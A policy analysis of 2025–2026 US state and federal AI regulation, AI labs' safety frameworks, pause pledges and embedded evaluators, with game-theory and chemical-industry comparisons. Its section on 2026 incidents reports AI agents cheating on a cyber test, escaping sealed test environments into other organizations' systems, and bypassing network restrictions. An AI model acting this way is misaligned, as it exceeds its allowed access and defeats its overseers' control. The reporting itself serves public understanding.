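Lawyers disagree about the cause. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) considers the rewrite a likely response to Trump's order and the lawsuit over the old act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* attributes it to several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and business. The dates help to separate these explanations:

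| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Legislators fail twice to agree on changes and postpone the act |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs his order |
| 17 March 2026 | A working group convened by Governor Polis publishes a draft |
| 9 April | xAI sues over the 2024 act |
| 24 April | The Justice Department joins the case |
| 27 April | A magistrate judge suspends enforcement at the parties' joint request |
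| 14 May | Polis signs the replacement |

The working group's draft, which LexBlog dates to 17 March, came more than three weeks before the lawsuit, so the suit cannot explain the draft's basic design. Trump's order might explain it. PYMNTS noted at the time that the lighter approach appeared partly designed to reduce the risk of preemption. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions the European Union's agreement to delay its own AI Act, but that came in May, too late to affect the draft.

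The lawsuit probably made the bill more likely to pass. Legislators who could not agree in 2025 approved the replacement by 57–6 and 34–1, according to LawFuel. In Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026), the sponsors said repealing the old act would make the suit moot. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had pushed the 2024 act into law, told Westword he was unhappy with the less comprehensive version and described it as a response to the Trump administration's direction on AI. His account is fairly strong evidence because sponsors rarely volunteer that they have retreated.

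But Colorado would probably have rewritten some of the act even without federal pressure. Businesses had complained about it since 2024, and it was due to take effect on 30 June. Polis also needed little persuading. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that he had publicly supported the ten-year moratorium. A forecaster who treated Colorado as a typical Democratic state would have overestimated the chance of similar retreats in California or New York.

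### States that went ahead

Connecticut and Illinois passed major AI laws even though, on paper, they faced the same funding threat as Virginia. Governor Ned Lamont signed Connecticut's law, SB 5, after CCIA asked him to veto it and warned that the law would fragment regulation.

| State | Main pressure | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | White House memo | Bill on advanced models died |
| Florida | House speaker sided with the White House | No House vote |
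| Tennessee, Nebraska | White House contact with lawmakers | Bills narrowed to chatbots |
| Virginia | Threat to broadband money | Most AI bills dropped or postponed to 2027 |
| Colorado | Trump's order, then a lawsuit | Act replaced with a narrower one |
| Connecticut | Threat to broadband money; industry veto request | Broad AI law signed |
| Illinois | Threat to broadband money | Law on advanced models signed |

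These cases don't show how often federal pressure works, because reporters notice bills that the White House attacks, and about 88% of state AI bills fail in a normal year anyway. A fairer test would compare similar bills with and without White House contact, but White House officials concentrated on Republican states, whose legislators had more to lose by defying a Republican president. PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts the number of those states at six or more. For a Democratic state, the amount of unspent broadband money is probably a better guide than the president's opposition.

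There is little sign that the threat of preemption made states hurry. Illinois passed its law within weeks, but the law's supporters talked mainly about Congress's failure to act. Stronger evidence would be a special session called to pass an AI law before Congress could block it.

### The federal bills

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026) reports that the framework asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability and to avoid creating a new regulator. It contained no bill, and Congress was unlikely to pass one quickly because the framework lacked support among Democrats. A forecaster should have treated it mainly as the administration's opening position.

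Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the first bipartisan text, a draft package called the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but let them regulate how people use those models. According to a document from Trahan's office, cited in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have "federalized" the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models. It would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data.

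IAPP's *A view from DC* says the draft's timing was "probably not a coincidence", since Illinois's legislature had passed its law just days earlier. Illinois may have influenced the release date or some details, but a draft that long could not have been written in a few days, and Obernolte was already writing a federal bill in April. Another possible cause is Anthropic's announcement that month of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits it with a remarkable shift in the White House's attitude to AI risks.

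Opponents objected mostly to the preemption clause. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but thought the clause would make it do more harm than good. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that it would turn a minimum standard for AI laws into a maximum.

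The sponsors then narrowed it. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties:

- All covered developers would have to publish reports on new models and report serious safety incidents.
- Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and a yearly outside audit.
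- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body.

The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. A supporter quoted in Capitol Releases said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption after feedback on the June draft.

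Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targeted, even though the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive. States would therefore probably have gained little by hurrying to pass laws before Congress acted, the way North Carolina's localities hurried to pass smoking rules.

The Federal Trade Commission released a draft statement against laws like Colorado's AI Act on 1 July, seven weeks after Colorado had replaced that act. The draft therefore could not have caused the replacement, but it could discourage other states from copying the original act. A forecaster should have given the draft less weight than a statute, because it was not final and courts might reject the commission's claim that federal regulation overrides such laws.

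### Why the link can have either sign

A federal ceiling makes later state laws less likely by blocking them. But state laws can make a ceiling more likely, because companies facing many different rules have more reason to lobby Congress for one. For example, CCIA used its count of state AI bills in an analysis where it claimed that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but the analysis shows how industry uses state activity to argue for federal action.

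The passage of several state AI laws can make the next one either more or less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Congress has a 10% chance of passing a ceiling in 2028, and a state has a 10% chance of passing an AI law in 2029 without a ceiling and a 1% chance with one. The state's overall chance is then 9.1%. If several other states pass laws in 2027 and the resulting lobbying raises the chance of a ceiling to 30%, the state's overall chance falls to 7.3%. But if those laws also serve as an example that raises this state's chance without a ceiling to 15%, its overall chance is 10.8%.

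Congress has sometimes acted quickly to override a strict state law. In 2003 California passed a ban on most unsolicited commercial email, starting in January 2004. That December, President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode most state rules on commercial email and allowed senders to keep emailing people until they opted out. In July 2016 Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food, and President Obama signed a more flexible federal labeling law later that month. In both cases, companies that sold nationwide faced a strict state rule with a firm start date.

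Congress has not passed a general data privacy law, although California passed one in 2018 and about 20 states now have one. A House committee approved a bipartisan bill by 53–2 in 2022, but it never reached the floor, partly because Californians did not want to weaken their own state's law. Another attempt, the SECURE Data Act, followed in April 2026. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal one, but it also gives more members of Congress a law in their own state to defend.

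The state laws on advanced AI currently look more like the privacy laws. Their requirements are similar enough that a company can meet them all at once, so replacing them is less urgent. The most likely exception is Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028.

### After the midterms

The November 2026 elections changed what each side could expect if talks failed. In June, Trahan was in the minority party and needed Republican partners to get any federal safety rules. The draft she negotiated with them included a temporary ceiling. From January, Democrats will choose which bills get a vote in both chambers. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced its ceiling with a floor. Lau and colleagues, citing *Politico*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also add audit and disclosure requirements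 for AI systems that help build their successors.

The election was probably only one reason for the change, since Trahan had already accepted narrower preemption in July, while Republicans still controlled Congress. The midterms mattered more for the last step, because after them losing Obernolte's support would hurt her less.

A federal floor would still change state law. California doesn't require outside audits, so the federal audit rules would apply there, while Illinois could keep any audit rules that were more protective. States would have little reason to copy the federal law, but they could go beyond it. They might therefore pass fewer but stricter new laws on advanced AI.

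Democrats cannot pass a floor alone. Their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto the result. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued in June that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan compromise. The midterms have not changed that, but they have made a ceiling much less likely and a floor more likely. States are now clearly more likely to keep their stricter laws, though the chance that Congress passes some form of preemption may have barely changed.

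Industry now has a harder choice. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would leave companies facing different rules in different states, but the states that Democrats have just taken over may also pass AI laws. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, says the goal is harmonized national rules rather than preemption for its own sake. A bargain is therefore possible if the federal rules are strict enough that few states want to exceed them.

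In early December 2026, a quick deal looked unlikely. Obernolte had suggested recombining his bills for a vote that month, but Democrats had little reason to accept a federal ceiling on state AI rules weeks before taking control. The dispute over AI in the year-end defense bill was also now about exports. House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on chip sales to China, whereas a year earlier Republican leaders had tried to use that year's bill to preempt state AI laws. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive. Fiefia and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect a comprehensive AI law within a year. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on advanced models, will enter the House in January and can defend it there.

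## Do AI labs' governance decisions follow one another?

No AI lab published a safety framework before September 2023, and most of the largest labs now have one. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pausing some of their work after their models had broken into other organizations' computers. In each case, the labs may have copied one another, or they may have responded to the same deadline, law or kind of accident. A surprise decision by one lab should change the forecast for the rest if labs copy one another, but should change it very little if they are all working to a published deadline.

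### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2026) dates its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three call for stronger safeguards once a model passes a danger threshold, but they use different labels. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, OpenAI scored each type of risk from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels".

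Anthropic writes that it wanted its safety policy to give other companies an example to draw on. But OpenAI published its framework only three months after Anthropic's policy, so it had probably started some of the work before Anthropic published. The same outside groups were also encouraging the labs. The British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was promoting policies of this type.

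The similar names of Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports are better evidence of copying. Anthropic introduced Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI's list of changes to its own framework in April 2025 included Capabilities Reports, a new name for its old scorecard, and Safeguards Reports. Shared advisers could explain the similar names, but two labs are much less likely to arrive separately at the same pair of documents than at the general idea of testing for danger.

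A lab can copy the design of a rival's policy without matching its strictness. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Mowshowitz thought that both early frameworks contained real and demanding commitments, but that OpenAI had set its thresholds for critical risk too high. Forecasts of whether a lab will adopt a rival's type of policy therefore need a separate question about the thresholds.

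### The Seoul deadline

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks or drafts that February. OpenAI, whose framework was already more than a year old, also issued an update on its voluntary commitments on 7 February (OpenAI, 2025).

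If each of those six companies had picked a month at random from the nine after Seoul, the chance of all six picking February would have been (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000. Imitation can also cause a rush, because each new framework makes the companies without one look worse. But imitation alone doesn't explain why this rush came in the month the companies had agreed on in advance. The deadline probably explains most of the timing, although several signatories, including the French company Mistral, missed it.

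The early frameworks still influenced what the companies promised at Seoul. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how they would respond if a model reached them, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had already done. Without those examples, the commitments might have been vaguer. A forecaster can therefore predict the content of later policies from the early frameworks and their timing from the deadline.

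Imitation has since become harder to detect because laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of these documents, so a lab that publishes a new framework may be complying with the law rather than copying a rival. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which has its own definitions of catastrophic risk.

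### Who signed the EU's code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI provides a small set of dated decisions by labs about the same text. The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with those duties. The code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

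| Date in 2025 | Lab | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 July | Mistral, OpenAI | Said they would sign |
| 18 July | Meta | Refused |
| 21 July | Anthropic | Said it would sign |
| 30 July | Google | Said it would sign |
| 31 July | xAI | Said it would sign only the safety and security chapter |
| By 1 August | Amazon, Microsoft | Appeared on the Commission's list of signatories |

Six of these eight labs signed the whole code, one signed part of it, and Meta refused. None of the others copied Meta's refusal, which counts against the idea that labs copy whichever rival announced its decision last. The signers may still have influenced one another, but the labs had months to comment on drafts, so some had probably decided before the first public announcement. The deadline alone could explain why they all announced their decisions within about three weeks.

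With only eight labs, the order of announcements can't settle whether the labs' decisions follow one another. If order were irrelevant, the single refusal would be equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between. Even a refusal that came last, after seven labs had agreed to sign at least part of the code, would happen by chance one time in eight.

The companies' objections are more informative. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, while xAI accepted the safety chapter but said other parts, including the copyright rules, would harm innovation. A forecaster should therefore look first at what the next voluntary code demands. Laplace's rule gives a lab a 70% chance of signing such a code in full (7 ÷ 10), with a 95% range from 40% to 93%. The estimate should be lower for a lab that depends on something the code restricts.

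### Clauses that depend on rivals

Labs have also made their own policies depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision said that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on this line. OpenAI said it would make such an adjustment only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level.

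Anthropic's original policy made no such allowance for ordinary competition. In the wording PC Gamer quotes, its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In March 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But a footnote added in October 2024 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI's similar clause came six months later. OpenAI may have copied the idea, or both labs may have had the same worry about careless competitors.

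In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, call this the policy's most significant update so far. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was changing its policy in anticipation of what rivals might do.

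The new policy replaced the pledge with three narrower commitments:

| Lab | Condition | What the lab may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements, subject to four conditions |
| Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
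| Anthropic (2026) | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Must match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic (2026) | A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its requirements if a rival is careless. Anthropic's commitments instead mostly require more of it when rivals are careful. But no commitment in the table requires a delay if Anthropic is one of several labs close to the frontier and even one of the others has weak safeguards, which could easily be the usual situation.

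The commitments are narrower still because "highly capable" covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The February version set that threshold at roughly double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. Whether Anthropic will delay a model under one of its first two commitments therefore depends on at least two events: a model must cross the threshold, and Anthropic must judge that the condition concerning its rivals holds.

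Later revisions softened the change but did not restore the pledge. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when none of the three commitments applied. The 8 July version keeps all three commitments and adds that, in other cases, the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. OpenAI's clause may change too. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so a forecaster should check the current text before relying on the 2025 wording.

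### A game between two labs

The value of a promise to match a rival depends on what each lab wants. A simple game with invented numbers can show this. Two labs each choose between restraint, such as delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, and racing to release it. Neither knows what the other will choose. The table gives one lab's payoffs in two versions of the game, which differ only in the rewards of racing.

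| The lab's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint (both versions) | 3 | 0 |
| Racing, first version | 2 | 2 |
| Racing, prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. The expected payoff from restraint is:

3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

In the first version, a lab that races gets 2 whatever its rival does. Restraint is therefore better only if 3p is greater than 2, which means that p, the chance that the rival holds back, must exceed two thirds. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Both labs would prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 3, but if each thinks there is only a 60% chance that the other will hold back, both will race and get 2.

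In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab does best by racing while its rival holds back, perhaps because it wins the rival's customers. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff from racing is 4p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. This is always one point more than the expected payoff from restraint, so a lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would not.

In a stag hunt, labs need good reason to believe one another, so inspections or a credible pledge may be enough. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than one point for racing.

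Repetition can also encourage restraint. Suppose the labs play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, and each will race forever once the other has raced. A lab that breaks a pattern of mutual restraint gains one point now and loses two in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction d of the one before, restraint is worthwhile when 2d ÷ (1 − d) is at least 1, so d must be at least one third. A lab may have a lower d if it expects the contest to end soon because one company is about to pull far ahead.

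Additional rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a lab has four rivals, and restraint has a payoff of 3 only if all four restrain. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of restraining, the chance that all four do is 41%. That is below the two-thirds threshold, so the lab should race. Each rival would need about a 90% chance of restraining to reach the threshold. If all four respond to the same events, the chance that they all restrain could be as high as 80%, so correlation between rivals can make restraint more attractive.

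A pledge helps only if labs that intend to race are less likely to make it than labs that intend to show restraint. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will show restraint. Suppose also that 90% of labs that intend to show restraint would make a public pledge, compared with 40% of those that intend to race. After hearing the pledge, the lab should raise its estimate to 69%, just enough to choose restraint in the first version of the game. If 60% of the labs that intend to race would also make the pledge, the estimate rises only to 60%, and the lab should still race.

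A lab might refuse to pause alone in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that holds back alone does badly in both. OpenAI's 2025 clause is therefore little evidence of which game the labs are playing. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors when all of them have strong safeguards is more relevant, since a lab in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would not want to keep it, but so far it is only a promise. The best test would be a period in which one lab verifiably slows down. In a stag hunt, rivals that trusted the slowdown would slow down too, while in a prisoner's dilemma they would speed up to take advantage. A researcher could compare the rivals' training runs and release dates with plans they had made beforehand. Release dates alone would be misleading, because labs often prepare a release for months.

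### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also describes how Anthropic's Claude models escaped from supposedly sealed tests and entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed these incidents at the end of July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own. OpenAI's disclosure probably gave Anthropic a reason to search its records.

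OpenAI then paused several kinds of work. By 10 August it had stopped activities that involved its upcoming model Astra and did not meet stricter security rules, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. Later that month it said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

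The two labs' pauses look more like responses to a common cause than imitation. Both labs had found that their most capable models could escape their test environments, and each had its own incident that could explain its decision. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards and not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach. A pause by a lab that had found no such problem in its own models would be stronger evidence of imitation.

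On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to pace the development of advanced AI. His call came too late to explain the August pauses. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September a model OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get past its network restrictions, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The escape was enough reason to pause, though Amodei's call might have made a long pause easier to defend.

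In the game, an accident lowers the payoff from racing. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1 in the first version, restraint becomes the better choice once the chance that rivals will match it exceeds one third, instead of two thirds. If the payoff falls below zero, the lab should pause whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's autumn pause fits this last case, since the company did not wait for anybody to match it. Such a pause is not evidence that the lab would also hold back a model it considered safe for the sake of an industry agreement.

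ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had replied to Amodei by implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, while citing Meta's own delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's code. Two cases are limited evidence, but they support the same distinction, suggesting that Meta is more willing to delay a model for its own reasons than to join a collective commitment.

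OpenAI has also described its slower releases as the result of its own rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company is pausing some training and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These concrete changes don't show whether OpenAI would have moved faster if its rivals had refused to slow down.

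### Matching the pledge on outside evaluators

Amodei's call included a promise that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk joined in one hour after Amodei's post, Altman after two and a half hours, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind after nine hours, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft after about 30 hours. These times come from the links to the posts in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from researchers and evaluators, because X, the social network, builds the time of each post into its identification number.

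This is the clearest example of labs following one another, although the idea of outside checks already had support. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a shared body to test advanced models before release. According to CNN, a July essay by Hassabis had prompted those talks. Amodei may therefore have caused the burst of public promises without changing most of the executives' minds.

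Anthropic acted first, naming Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator in September. But Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and the Forum had argued in its letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's agreement with METR was closer to the original promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's call, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessors. They still could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

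METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them. These terms seem to have come from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

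OpenAI took until 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge, to publish *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviors such as deception.

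OpenAI's restrictions on assessors talking to staff are the clearest sign that it did not fully match its rival. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

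Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher and says OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, which is a reason for some caution, but less partisan observers agree on the central point. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the program and praises the choice of partners, but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

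Access would not guarantee a thorough investigation. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human's. Six people with complete access to a large lab could also have more material than they could analyze themselves.

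It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's program was a response to Anthropic. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which the company signed after Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention the pledge. Altman probably made the pledge on 12 September because of Anthropic's example, but the accord may help explain why OpenAI kept part of it.

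A forecaster's score would have depended on the exact question asked. "Will OpenAI embed outside evaluators by the end of 2026?" would resolve Yes. "Will it give them access comparable to an employee's?" would probably resolve No on the terms announced in November, because OpenAI's assessors cannot talk freely to its staff. In September, a forecaster could reasonably have thought a Yes much more likely on the first question than on the second, since Altman had publicly promised to match a rival but had not yet negotiated any terms.

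## When do lab decisions bring on regulation, and when do they replace it?

An AI lab that withholds a model or invites outside evaluators may make a law less likely, because legislators see less need for one. The lab's decision may also make a law more likely, by revealing a danger or showing that companies can operate under a rule. Long before any lab had a safety framework, economists worked out the first possibility for the chemical industry.

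### Restraint under threat of law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) describes a three-stage game. Firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to pay the cost of organizing and lobbying for a law, which the firms would lobby against. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules exist. Because the firms can foresee how consumers will respond, they may cut just enough pollution that lobbying for a law is not worth the cost to consumers.

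An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for AI. Suppose each point of restraint costs the labs one point and is worth one point to the public. If the labs do nothing, a campaign will win a law requiring 10 points of restraint. If they have already restrained themselves by z points, the law will be milder, but the total will still rise to 10 + z/2. A campaign therefore gains the public:

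(10 + z/2) − z = 10 − z/2

If campaigners lose 6 points by campaigning, the labs can prevent a campaign by offering 8, because the campaign would then gain only 6, which just offsets the loss. The labs would prefer this to a law, under which they would lose 10 points to compliance and, say, 1 to lobbying.

| Cost of a campaign | Restraint needed to prevent it | What the labs do | Public's net gain |
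|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | Restrain themselves | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | Restrain themselves | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | Restrain themselves | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | Fight the law | 6 |

As campaigning gets cheaper, the labs offer more restraint, until the restraint needed to prevent the law would cost them more than the law itself. They then offer none and fight the law. In the original model, this collapse happens only under some conditions. Because it can happen, Maxwell and colleagues warn that governments can hurt consumers by subsidizing consumers' campaigns, as happens here when the cost of campaigning falls from 5 to 4. Forecasters should therefore not assume that a growing threat of regulation always makes labs more careful.

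Two of the model's assumptions fit AI labs poorly. The first is that voluntary cuts are binding, for example because a factory has installed cleaner equipment. Anthropic, by contrast, dropped its pledge to pause within three years of making it, and legislators have less reason to give up a law in return for a promise that a company can withdraw. The second is that firms coordinate, which makes it easier to prevent a law. A lab that acts alone bears the full burden of its restraint, while its rivals share the benefit of avoiding a law. The model still allows some prevention without coordination, but only when campaigning is fairly expensive.

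### What happened with toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that federal law did not regulate at the time. From 1987, US companies had to report their releases of such chemicals, which made it easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. Total releases of the 17 fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of residents who belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. States where this share was higher had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. Since pollution might itself affect membership, the researchers also predicted membership from traits such as education and voting, and found that the predicted figures were still strongly related to releases.

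This supports the theory, but other explanations are possible. Members of conservation groups may also be customers, neighbors or employees who push companies to clean up even when no law is expected. Investors may matter too. The paper cites research showing that companies whose share prices fell most when the government first published the data later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Comparable data from before 1987 also didn't exist, so nobody could check whether releases were already falling.

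A rough comparison comes from 1991, when the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to voluntarily cut releases of 17 chemicals. Those releases fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for the other chemicals companies had to report. Companies may have responded partly because they took the request as a warning that rules would follow, though the agency also offered publicity and technical help.

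### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a closer parallel to labs' safety frameworks. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands and damaged the whole industry's reputation. One stated aim was to avoid government intervention (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members had to adopt over 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

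King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that companies with high emissions for their size and type of business were more likely to take part. Members did not improve faster than other chemical companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The association had expelled nobody for failing to follow the codes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later studied 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

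In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found the opposite for accidents. They estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year per 100 plants. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

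Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents than to reduce routine pollution because an explosion is visible and expensive for the company, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI labs respond similarly, voluntary measures should be strongest against failures that embarrass or endanger the lab, such as an agent breaking out of a test, and weaker against harms that are hard to trace to one company. Outsiders would also need a way to check these measures, so the independence of embedded evaluators matters.

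### When restraint becomes the template for a law

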